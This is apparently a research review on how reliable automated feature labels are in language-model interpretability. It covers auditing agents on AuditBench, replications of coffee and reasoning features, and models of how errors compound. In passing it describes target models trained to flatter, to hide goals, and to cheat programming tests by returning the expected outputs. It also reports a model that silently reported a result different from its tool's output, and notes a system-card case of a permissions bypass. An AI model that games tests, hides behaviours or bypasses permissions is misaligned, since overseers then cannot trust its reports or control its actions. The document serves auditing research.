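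Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were "key to winning". In one example, the agent used interpretability to guess that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by checking the target's behaviour. They warn that the scores may be unrepresentative because they developed the agents on the same game.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 agents could win with an SAE trained on the target's own data, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. The first SAE may therefore have worked as a complicated way of searching the training data. That would be less help to an outside auditor, who usually can't get that data.

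Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with a newer agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an SAE trained only on general text. The SAE did not reliably raise the win rate in any combination of tools. Its features helped the agents describe individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none represented the idea of reward-model bias. Because of this missing feature, rather than a wrong label, an agent could correctly conclude that the target tends to add chocolate and still not know why.

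Agents with a natural language autoencoder did better and could win without any access to the training data. However, the scoring rule treated descriptions of the target's internals as evidence, so an agent could win by reporting a description that presented the model's behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The researchers added this rule because they thought the 2025 version gave such reports too little credit. The rule is reasonable when the true answer is known, but in a real audit the description might be false.

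### Fifty-six targets in AuditBench

AuditBench tests agents on many more targets. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or opposing AI regulation. They made four versions for each behaviour, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour to teach it, and one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

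The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens and then listed ten guesses about the target's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess matched. Each set of tools had 896 runs, 16 for each target.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of target. The agent succeeded in 52% to 58% of runs with the three best tools. These tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran them through the target and returned the results, all without reading activations.

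The labels clearly helped in one case. For a target that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool returned features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, and the agent then questioned the target about AI policy until the bias appeared. But this target was one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, including the cut-off for the theme filter, so the gain may be smaller on a new target. Three other tools found the same behaviour in 14 or 15 of the 16 runs.

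In another case, the agents did not use a relevant label. One target had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The tool returned the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which points towards the cheating. The agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

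AuditBench gives the agent ten guesses, which makes a wrong label look less harmful than it could be in practice. If a label leads the agent to accuse the target of something it doesn't do, the agent loses only one guess. The wrong label would affect the result only if it used up effort that the agent needed to find the right answer. In an audit of a real model, someone would have to investigate the false accusation.

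The target models may also be unusually easy to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues argue that narrow training leaves concepts active that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an agent can look for these out-of-place concepts. Behaviours that arise without such training usually depend on something in the prompt.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, they showed Gemma 3 27B a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30 replies, so the names "max" and "min" apparently caused the mistake.

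They turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions. The agent reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer comes from running the edit, and is yes if the change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15.

Some agents had only the conversation, and others also had the labels. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

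| Agent | Conversation only | With feature labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 |

The labels helped none of the three agents, and Gemini did clearly worse with them. Results were similar on a second target model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and tokens, and at every setting Opus's score with labels stayed within 0.005 of its score without them. They also had another model, Claude Fable 5, try overnight to improve the instructions and settings, without success.

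Opus changed many of its individual answers, which its overall score doesn't show. With labels, it gave a different yes-or-no answer on 13% of the claims where the edit mattered and 8% of those where it didn't, or about 138 of 1,294 claims. Of these changes, 76% in the first group and 71% in the second were towards "no effect". These rounded figures imply that about 56 wrong answers became right and about 82 right answers became wrong.

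Two runs of the same agent would disagree on some claims by chance, so the labels did not cause every change. But chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so the consistent shift towards "no effect" suggests that the agent treated the tool's output as evidence. The area under the curve barely changed because it measures how well the agent ranked the claims, not the threshold it used to separate yes from no.

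A list of labels is poorly suited to predicting whether an edit will fix a mistake. Suppose the randomNum script had the invented labels "random number generation" and "minimum and maximum values". Both would be accurate, but the agent can already see that information in the code, and neither shows whether renaming the parameters would fix the mistake. An agent that expects the list to include the important cause may take its absence as a sign that the edit won't matter.

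The published examples of agents drawing conclusions from what a description omits involve natural language autoencoders, whose output is easier to follow than a list of features. In one, Gemma was asked to write an introduction to a tabloid story titled "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented a tale of secret charity. The description of the word "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the agent concluded that replacing "Crew" with "Fans" would change nothing, but the replacement made the charity story disappear. Tian and colleagues found that a feature can stay inactive on text that fits it, so drawing conclusions from omissions is also risky with feature labels.

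In another example, the descriptions misled an agent directly. Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals but had no channel name, so it used "xqc", the default value from an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that point referred to famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc for being famous and that changing the default would not matter. The agent without the descriptions noticed where the name came from and answered correctly.

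The researchers had no obvious reason to want this result. Karvonen was the lead author of an earlier paper on activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and the other three helped write the paper on natural language autoencoders. Neither tool improved the agents' predictions. The test is limited because the agents could not run their own experiments, which would have given them the answer.

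### An experiment with false labels

These comparisons show what happens when an agent gains or loses a whole tool, but they don't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of having more text to read. Separating the two would require keeping the tool and changing what the labels say. A suitable experiment would have five groups of agents.

| What the agent receives | What the comparison would show |
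|---|---|
| Chat only | How well it does without features |
| Real labels | Whether the tool helps at all |
| Labels swapped at random between features | Whether the content of the labels matters |
| Activating texts without labels | Whether the agent does better when it reads the evidence itself |
| Labels changed to point to one false theme | How often it reports a behaviour the model doesn't have |

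If agents succeeded equally often with real and randomly swapped labels, the labels' content would not be helping them. If they did worse with swapped labels than with chat alone, they would be trusting the labels too much. The last case matters most for safety because real errors can be systematic. For example, an explainer that often mistakes thriller plots for deception would consistently give agents the same false lead.

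Researchers could run the experiment on AuditBench if they swapped the labels after the theme filter and also counted false accusations. Random labels rarely share a theme, so the filter would discard most of them if the swap came first. With 896 runs per group, the researchers could detect a change in the success rate of about five percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues' questions would take less compute, because each needs only a single estimate, and any increase in changed answers would be easy to count.

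### Can behavioural tests correct a bad label?

A common defence of interpretability tools is that they only suggest hypotheses, which the agent then tests by talking to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using natural language autoencoders this way. The agent did so in the bottled-water and AI-regulation examples, where it took an idea from the tool and confirmed it in the target's behaviour. If either idea had been wrong, a few questions would probably have exposed it.

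But those questions take effort away from other ideas. AuditBench measured this with a different tool, which gave the agent summaries of 50 conversations between the target and Petri, an automated testing program. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used those questions to pursue ideas taken from them. The summaries helped agents find a model that always deferred to users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but agents found a model that withheld information to protect animals less often (37 of 64 runs, down from 60). Overall success fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The summaries described real conversations with the target, so they were probably better evidence than a feature label.

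Agents also don't always run the tests available to them. In two-thirds of the AuditBench runs that offered a text-completion tool, the agent never used it. Parkhamchuk and Payne's label-writing agent, which could steer features, mostly reworded its labels to raise their score. Like a keyword search, testing can't recover a feature whose label hid its real role.

Researchers also disagree about whether agents need help coming up with hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four unusual behaviours that the natural language autoencoder had helped explain, described each one to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and it was usually the first. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model can nearly always reach a roughly correct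 hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, which would make choosing between hypotheses an important skill to improve. However, they knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions and may have unintentionally included hints.

Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, think that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy and that thinking of the right one is hard. The two teams were studying different problems. In AuditBench the agent has to discover what the model does, and there are countless possibilities. Karvonen and colleagues start from a known behaviour and ask what causes it, which leaves far fewer. A label that names a topic can therefore be useful for discovering a behaviour, where an error wastes some questions, but it is weak evidence about what causes the behaviour.

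### Labelled features in system cards

Behavioural tests are least able to settle the matter in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic frequently uses tools like these in its system cards. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it applied them in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Most of the examples come with a warning about how far to trust the tools.

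In one case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used labelled features to check an explanation from another method. The model had to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. A natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then made an attribution graph, in which an "ends in 91" feature from the early calculation outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

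Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence than one method alone, but the second method is reliable only if those two feature names are accurate. Patel and colleagues' arithmetic test showed that labels written from ordinary web text can describe number features very poorly. A stronger check would be to test whether the "ends in 91" feature activates on other sums ending in 91 and stays inactive on the rest.

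Researchers can't compare the autoencoder's descriptions with what the model really believes about being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether signs of test awareness in the descriptions rose and fell as expected. These signs were more common in test conversations than in ordinary use, and steering the model towards or away from awareness changed them in the expected direction. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic reduced them or left them unchanged. On seven of 16 tests, the descriptions showed signs of awareness in more than 5% of conversations although the model never mentioned being tested.

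Developers could apply the same checks to a feature labelled "test scenarios", but the feature might still respond to tests as a topic, just as DeLeeuw and colleagues' deception features may have responded to the topic of deception. The autoencoder flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations. Both were about designing evaluations, so the flags may reflect that topic and not any internal representation that the model was being tested.

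Karvonen and colleagues give further cautions in a blog post about their results. A system card might include the statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This reassures a reader only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without seeing the bypass as legitimate, and their results offer little support for such causal claims. Researchers also often take these readings after the model has acted, when a representation of past deception could look like an intention to deceive. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools only as "suggestive evidence".

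The post also points out that most case studies in system cards have no comparison with someone who read only the conversation, so a reader can't tell whether the tool revealed anything new. It still defends the tools, because the tested behaviours were mostly simple mistakes and a model may represent a plan to fool a grader more clearly than a coding error. That is possible, but adding the comparison would take little work.

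## Which published claims were found to rest on bad labels, and how often does this happen?

Nobody appears to have counted how often a wrong feature label has led to a wrong published claim. Eleven claims have been tested or can reasonably be questioned. In most of them, a wrong label is only one possible source of error, and in no case has a wrong label alone been shown to overturn a paper's main conclusion. The longest dispute is about "reasoning features", many of which turned out to respond to words such as "wait" and "let's".

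### Why there is no count

The nearest thing to an audit is *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), which examined whether ten interpretability papers, including Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet, disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, but not whether their labels are right. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to classify explainability papers, including 187 from two 2025 conferences. One criterion was whether a paper claims to test that its explanations are faithful to the model, but such a claim would not show that anyone had checked a label.

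Calculating how often published claims rest on bad labels would require many replications and a list of the papers whose conclusions depend on a label, and nobody keeps such a list. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) argues that replications, negative results and partial results often don't fit into papers, and proposes a shared platform for them.

Labels also change. Neuronpedia relabelled ten layers of Gemma-2-2B in 2025, so someone who looks up a feature from an older paper may find a different label from the one the researchers read. Neuronpedia shows the method and explainer model beside a label, but these don't tell a reader what the earlier label was.

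Error rates for labels aren't enough to estimate how often published claims rest on bad ones. If 4% of labels are false, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, and errors are independent, a paper that relies on six labels has a 22% chance of relying on at least one that is false. But researchers choose features and often check them, so their labels are not a random sample. One false label among six may also not change the paper's conclusion.

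Searching thousands of features can also turn up many false matches. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual ways of validating features do not control the false discovery rate, the share of reported findings that are false. In the hypothetical search for "deception", false matches outnumbered genuine ones at an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Coffee and coffins

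Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) made the fullest attempt to repeat a well-known result with open tools, in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. Because they could not use Claude 3 Sonnet, they used Llama 3.1 8B, a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and Neuronpedia's labels, which o4-mini had written.

The basic results held. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and activated more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. With the feature turned up, it wrote about coffee. Features labelled as sadness, hypothetical phrases and lists also behaved as their labels suggested.

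Other labels failed:

- A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" activated on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".
- A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" activated on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals".
- A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also activated on a photographer's exposure settings.
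- A feature labelled as discussions of climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens, so its presence in a text says almost nothing about the topic.

The "coff" label is strictly false, because the feature tracks a string of letters rather than a subject. Layer 29 is close to the output, so the feature may mainly help the model write words that begin with "coff". That would explain the switch to "casket", which has the same meaning but different letters.

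Labels also failed to separate similar features. Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for the café feature and "Pinot Noir" for the one about wine and coffee. By their measure, only two of the five lists got the strongest response from the matching feature. The wine-and-coffee feature did not activate on "coffee" alone but did activate on "cup of poison".

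Steering was fragile even when the label seemed right. Turning up a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5, but at strengths 6 and 8 the model named hot tea first.

These examples show that bad labels are easy to find in a public library, but they don't measure how common bad labels are. Ronge and colleagues chose them by hand and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They also tested a different model and different SAEs, so they did not show that any particular label in Anthropic's paper was wrong. They criticize that paper's general claim, which rests on examples that worked. *EIS XIII*, a forum post, made a similar complaint about illustrative examples when Anthropic's paper came out in May 2024, about 20 months before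 the replication.

### The original claim about reasoning features

The dispute over reasoning features began in March 2025 with *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, by Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model had been trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

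To find features for reasoning, they compared DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems with standard written solutions. They picked ten words that were much more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and treated those words as signs of uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Examples of such words in their paper include "maybe", "but" and "wait". They then scored every feature:

ReasonScore = A · Hᵅ − B

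Here A is the feature's share of all feature activation on the ten words, and B is its share on all other words. H measures, from 0 to 1, how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, and α was set to 0.7. A feature that activates only on "wait" has an H of 0, so it cannot get a positive score.

The researchers inspected the 100 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 30. GPT-4o then compared the model's outputs with each feature turned up and down, and sorted the features into groups such as "Self-Correction and Backtracking". The researchers called their results the "first mechanistic account of reasoning in LLMs".

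In the version Galichin and colleagues published in 2026, the score also covers a few tokens on either side of each reasoning word, and the list has 46 features. The main evidence that these features matter comes from steering. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, the model solved 16 problems without steering and 17 to 20 with one of seven selected features turned up. Steering also made most of the answers longer.

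This evidence is weaker because Galichin and colleagues picked promising features for their final experiments by testing all 46 on another set of mathematics problems. In that test, nine features improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. Gains on AIME are a fairer check, but each extra problem solved adds 3.3 points.

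### Cue words or reasoning?

A feature chosen because it activates on "wait" will respond to that word, but it may not represent what the model is doing when it writes the word. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, about ten months after the first version of the claim.

They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature if it activates much more on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and still activates when someone rewords the reasoning. They used 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, including Galichin and colleagues' own SAE, and for each took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning and ordinary web text.

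Inserting a few of each feature's strongest words or phrases into ordinary text raised activation by at least a small but statistically significant amount in 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For Galichin and colleagues' SAE, the figure was 77% with one set of reasoning texts and 59% with the other.

That count includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the combinations reported in the main text, 23% to 66% of features showed large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. The test also uses the words that most strongly activate each feature, so a feature that correctly detects airports would probably fail it too. Failing does matter for a claim about reasoning, because the ordinary text contains no reasoning.

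For features that passed, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro examples of what activated them and asked it to guess the pattern. It then had up to ten rounds to write two kinds of counterexample:

1. Text without reasoning that raised the feature above half of its maximum on the reasoning examples.
2. A rewording of a reasoning example that lowered the feature below 5% of that maximum.

They tested 248 features this way and classified none as genuine. Many of the features responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down" or to textbook phrases such as "We are given".

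The result of zero out of 248 is less conclusive than it sounds because the test is very strict. Karne found that ordinary content features miss 7% to 15% of reworded English sentences, so an adversary given ten rounds could probably defeat many features that nobody disputes. Running the same procedure on features for coffee or airports would show how much of the result is specific to reasoning.

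### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might pick out cue words even if the model does represent reasoning. Suppose the model's state during reasoning has two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The first part is a cue, such as "wait", which always points in the same direction v₁. The second, g, is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread over many directions. An SAE is trained with a penalty, λ, for using features. In this simplified model, the penalty reduces every component by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than that.

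In an example with invented numbers, both parts have size 1, the second is spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The cue drops from 1 to 0.8. Each component of the second part typically has size 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so the SAE discards most of them and keeps only about 1% of that part's squared size. The SAE therefore has a clear feature for "wait" and almost nothing for the reasoning around it.

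Ma and colleagues call this a stylised model, and it leaves out how SAEs learn their directions. It fits their results but doesn't prove that the results arose this way.

### What remains of the claim

Ma and colleagues tested 100 features from the same SAE that Galichin and colleagues had used, but they selected them by a different measure and did not test Galichin and colleagues' 46. Those 46 were selected with ReasonScore, which is based on activation on and around ten words, so they probably depend on cue words at least as much as the 100 do, but nobody has shown this feature by feature.

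Steering doesn't settle the dispute either. A feature that makes the model write "wait" more often could lead it to reconsider and improve its answers without representing reconsideration. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple changes to the wording and length of a model's reasoning raised benchmark scores. When they turned up each of their own top three features in Gemma-3-12B, the model solved 6, 3 and 8 AIME problems, compared with 8 without steering. These features and this model were different from the disputed ones.

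The paper's conclusion applies only to single features chosen by how their activation differs between texts. Reasoning could still be spread over many features, or a feature could combine a cue with part of the reasoning.

Later evidence also suggests that form and reasoning are hard to separate. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trained SAEs on another DeepSeek-R1 model and suppressed its most active features. This consistently disrupted mathematical formatting and the boxes around final answers. In thinking mode, the model also wrote longer but less informative text. The paper concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is not a separate module.

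In May 2026, four months after the challenge, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still cited ReasonScore as "direct evidence" that sparse features can reveal internal reasoning. Ma and colleagues list ten papers, including Galichin and colleagues', that interpret SAE features as related to reasoning in a broadly similar way. A flaw in the approach could affect all of them, but each would need its own test.

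### Similar trouble with personal data and known names

Two other studies tested features that researchers had used to control a model's behaviour. In both, the feature labels may be less of a problem than how researchers measured the features' effects.

Some researchers try to stop models from leaking personal data by suppressing SAE features that seem to encode it, and usually judge success by whether the private text becomes less probable. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three models on invented medical records and tested the method in 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data. By the usual measure, 17 seemed to work. Only one passed a stricter test, which also required the private text to become harder to extract and the effect to be at least five times that of a random change of the same size.

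In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, random directions reduced the probability of the private text more than the features Lee and colleagues chose did. In three of the nine combinations of model and layer, their selection method picked the same feature for names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. They chose features by effect rather than by automated label, so a wrong label can't explain these failures.

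In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino retested a 2024 finding by Ferrando and colleagues, who had identified features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. The detection result held in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, where the best feature separated known from unknown names with an area under the ROC curve of 0.814. Steering that feature had no effect on when the model declined to answer. Switching off 200 features raised incorrect answers about known names from 62% to 77% and reduced correct answers from 8% to none. A label such as "known entity" would accurately describe what the feature detects but would mislead someone who wanted to use it to control the model's behaviour.

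### Authors who changed their wording

No published correction or retraction appears to cite a wrong feature label as the reason. Some researchers have made their claims more cautious without saying why. Galichin and colleagues promised the first mechanistic account of reasoning in the 2025 version of their paper, but in the 2026 version they call their work a "first step" towards one. They still say that the features are causally linked to reasoning. Ronge and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues dropped the phrase "non-cherry-picked tasks of practical value" from their paper in a 2025 update, and see this as a possible sign of growing caution. However, reviewers often ask for such changes, and neither edit shows that anyone had found a bad label.

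The forum post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* describes the clearest change of mind. Its author stopped trusting the usual labels after the near-chance scores on 40 Gemma features. The test was preliminary and was not a published claim.

### The documented cases

The table lists the claims discussed so far in which a label or a feature's name played a part. "Same study" means the researchers found and reported the problem themselves.

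| Claim | What the label contributed | What was wrong | Who caught it, and how | Delay | Is the label the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 GPT-2 XL neurons have high-scoring labels (OpenAI) | It was the result | Labels missed half of the strings that activate the neurons | Huang and colleagues, with new test texts | Same year | Mostly, though neurons are hard to label |
| Matching Neuronpedia's labels shows that a model describes features well (Li and colleagues) | Served as the correct answers | Bad labels caused 43.5% of 100 complete disagreements | Same team, by hand | Same study | Yes |
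| SAE features are interpretable and can steer large models (Templeton and colleagues) | Summarised the features | Labels failed for "coff", "mor" and others in another model | Ronge and colleagues, with short texts and steering | About 20 months | Partly; nobody retested the original features |
| Some features drive reasoning (Galichin and colleagues) | Named the features' functions | Similar features respond to cue words | Ma and colleagues, with inserted words and rewordings | About 10 months | One of several; the selection method may matter more |
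| SAE features steer far worse than fine-tuning (Wu and colleagues) | Chose the features | Many of them hardly affect the output | Arad and colleagues, by measuring output effects | Same year | One of several |
| Features labelled "deception" track a model's lies (DeLeeuw and colleagues' starting assumption) | Chose the features | Four of five were inactive in most transcripts with lies | Same team, by reading activations | Same study | One of several |
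| Amplifying a "company" group changes the founder the model names (Birardi and Paulo) | Named the group | The group probably represented the product | Same team, by reading the output | Same study | Probably |
| Suppressing certain features reduces leaks of personal data | Described what the features encode | Random changes often did as well or better | Lee and colleagues, with random controls | About a year | Possibly; the test did not use labels |
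| Features for known names affect whether a model makes things up (Ferrando and colleagues) | Named the features | In another model, steering one did nothing | Vicentino, with steering and checks of the answers | Unclear | Probably not; the name fits what the feature detects |
| Suppressing deception features makes a model more honest about being conscious (Berg and colleagues) | Gave the result its meaning | Not established | No direct test | Open | Possibly |
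| 108 features in Qwen3-4B are "deception features" (Lim and colleagues) | Identified them as deceptive | Most labels are about secrecy | No direct test | Open | No; the labels may be right and the name too strong |

Only the first two rows give clear evidence of wrong labels. In six of the eleven cases, other researchers raised the problem. Only Huang et al. and Arad et al. retested the labels or features behind the original result. The others tested the same idea on different features, and usually on a different model, so the original claims could still be right.

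We can't estimate from these cases how often published claims rest on bad labels, because they are claims that someone chose to recheck. We don't know how many others would fail a recheck.

### Errors that leave no trace

Every error in the table produced something a person could notice, such as a coffin in a list of coffee texts or a steered model that talked about the wrong product, but several kinds of error would produce no such sign.

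When a label hides a relevant feature, nothing in the results looks odd. The feature that made DeLeeuw and colleagues' model confess, for example, was labeled as articles and linking words. A team that searched only for "honesty" would miss it and could still publish a plausible account.

A wrong label can also lead to an experiment that finds nothing. If a researcher steers a feature labeled "coffee" that actually responds to the letters "coff" and gets a muddled answer, they will probably try another feature. The failure doesn't appear in any paper, and the wrong label stays in the library for others to use.

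Other labeling errors go unnoticed because the experiment works despite them. An experiment on a group of features labeled "Texas", for example, would probably still work if the group included a feature for Southern cities. Repeating it would give the same result, so the error would remain hidden.

Finally, outsiders can't check labels on private models. Ronge and colleagues had to assume that Llama's features are similar enough to Claude's to be informative. If a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet has a label wrong in the same way as "references to coffee", only someone at Anthropic could test it on the text about a coffin.

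## Do label errors compound when AI output feeds further research?

Label errors probably compound when a study passes labels through several steps, but nobody appears to have traced wrong feature labels from one paper into the next. The closest long-term evidence comes from protein databases, where software has copied short descriptions between entries for decades and measured error rates have risen. Errors should spread less easily among feature labels, because an explainer usually writes each label from the feature's own example texts instead of copying it from another feature.

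### Five labels in one explanation

Suppose a researcher explains a model's answer with a circuit of five features, and the explanation fails if any of the five labels is wrong. If each label has a probability e of being wrong and the errors are independent, then:

P(all five hold) = (1 − e)⁵

The 50-feature audit by Parkhamchuk and Payne supplies several values of e, depending on which failures count.

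| Failures counted | Error rate | All five labels hold | All ten hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 4% | 82% | 66% |
| Also labels that miss the feature's effect on the output | 18% | 37% | 14% |
| Also labels with the wrong scope | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| Also labels that are hard to read | 38% | 9% | 1% |

For a circuit, the 18% error rate is probably a better guide than the 4% rate. A circuit is a claim about how features influence one another and the answer, so a label that describes only the preceding text can mislead even if it is true. The 38% rate is too pessimistic, because an 89-word label can be accurate. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for false labels alone is about 1% to 14%. The chance that all five labels are true could therefore be anywhere from 47% to 95%.

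Errors in the labels are probably not independent, because Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all 50 labels from the same kind of evidence. For example, if most of a circuit's features are near the output, several of their labels could be wrong because Delphi's explainer never receives the tokens that a feature promotes.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose half of the labels are wrong in three circuits out of ten, and about 4% are wrong in the other seven. The overall error rate is still 18%, but the clustering raises the chance that all five labels in a circuit are right from 37% to 57%. It also raises the chance that three or more are wrong from 4% to 15%. Wrong labels that share a cause may also agree with one another, and a reader could take that agreement as evidence that the labels are right.

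*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug study with 10,000 observations and several AI annotators. An annotator with excellent overall accuracy can substantially bias the study's conclusion if its errors are correlated with the variables of interest, and two annotators with similar accuracy can cause very different biases. Similarly, an average error rate for feature labels doesn't show whether the errors fall on the features that a particular claim depends on.

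Using several explainers would make the errors less alike. According to *DECODE*, explainers differ in their priors and linguistic biases, and often write contradictory labels for the same feature. These contradictions at least alert the reader to a possible error. But many models share some weaknesses. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that current models struggle to recognise patterns of letters from a few examples. Three explainers with that weakness could all miss a feature for tokens ending in "u".

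### When each step builds on the last

A circuit uses several labels at once. Reuse is different, because one piece of research takes the output of another as its starting point and may add mistakes. A simple model describes it:

e′ = (1 − c)(e + (1 − e)m)

Here e and e′ are the shares of claims that are wrong before and after a step. The step makes a share m of the correct claims wrong, and then someone corrects a share c of all the wrong claims.

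Suppose all claims are correct at the start, each step makes 18% of the correct claims wrong (m), and checking then fixes 50% of the wrong ones (c). After the first step 18% of claims are wrong, and checking reduces that to 9%. The second step makes 18% of the remaining 91% wrong, which raises the total to about 25%, and checking reduces it to 13%. After a few more steps the share settles near 15%, where corrections balance new mistakes. If checking catches nothing, the share of wrong claims rises from 18% to 33% to 45% over the first three steps, reaches 86% after ten and continues towards 100%.

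The share at which errors settle is:

e* = (1 − c)m / (1 − (1 − c)(1 − m))

| Share caught at each step | Long-run error if m = 4% | Long-run error if m = 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 15% |
| 20% | 14% | 42% |
| 10% | 26% | 62% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Checking claims can matter more than producing them carefully. A process that spoils only 4% of claims at each step but catches a tenth of the errors ends up with 26% of its claims wrong, while one that spoils 18% and catches half of the errors ends up with 15% wrong. Careful work mainly delays the buildup of errors. Without any checking, half of the claims are wrong after four steps if each step spoils 18%, and after 17 steps if each step spoils 4%.

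The model probably overstates how often checks catch old errors. It uses the same catch rate for old and new errors, but an error that has already survived one check is likely to be harder to spot. If checks caught half of the new errors and none of the old ones, the share would keep rising. With m at 18%, it would reach 61% after ten steps.

Some interpretability studies already contain short chains in which AI output feeds later steps. The model that rated Patel and colleagues' 1,000 attribution graphs and the classifier that extended the experts' verdicts in *DECODE* both used descriptions or numbers, without the texts that activate the features, so they had little chance of correcting an earlier mistake.

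More processing can also spoil a good label. In several runs, Parkhamchuk and Payne's labelling agent reached a correct label, kept refining it and finished with a worse one. They observed that early findings got buried during long runs.

### Thirty years of copied protein labels

Biologists can read the sequence of a protein much faster than they can find out what it does. Public databases store each sequence with a short note on its function, such as the chemical reaction an enzyme speeds up. Software writes most of these notes, usually by copying the note from a similar protein.

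*Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* describes 99 protein entries labelled "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative". Of these, 62 fall into eight families of similar proteins, as one would expect if software had copied the label, misspelling included, within each family.

An annotation copied from one protein to a similar one is wrong if the original was wrong or if the two proteins have different functions. This is the reuse model with no errors caught. Gilks and colleagues introduced a probability model of this process for a simple database in 2002. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (2005) extended it to databases arranged in levels. In that paper, Gilks, Audit and colleagues warned that copying creates "chains of misannotation", in which each wrong entry becomes a source for others.

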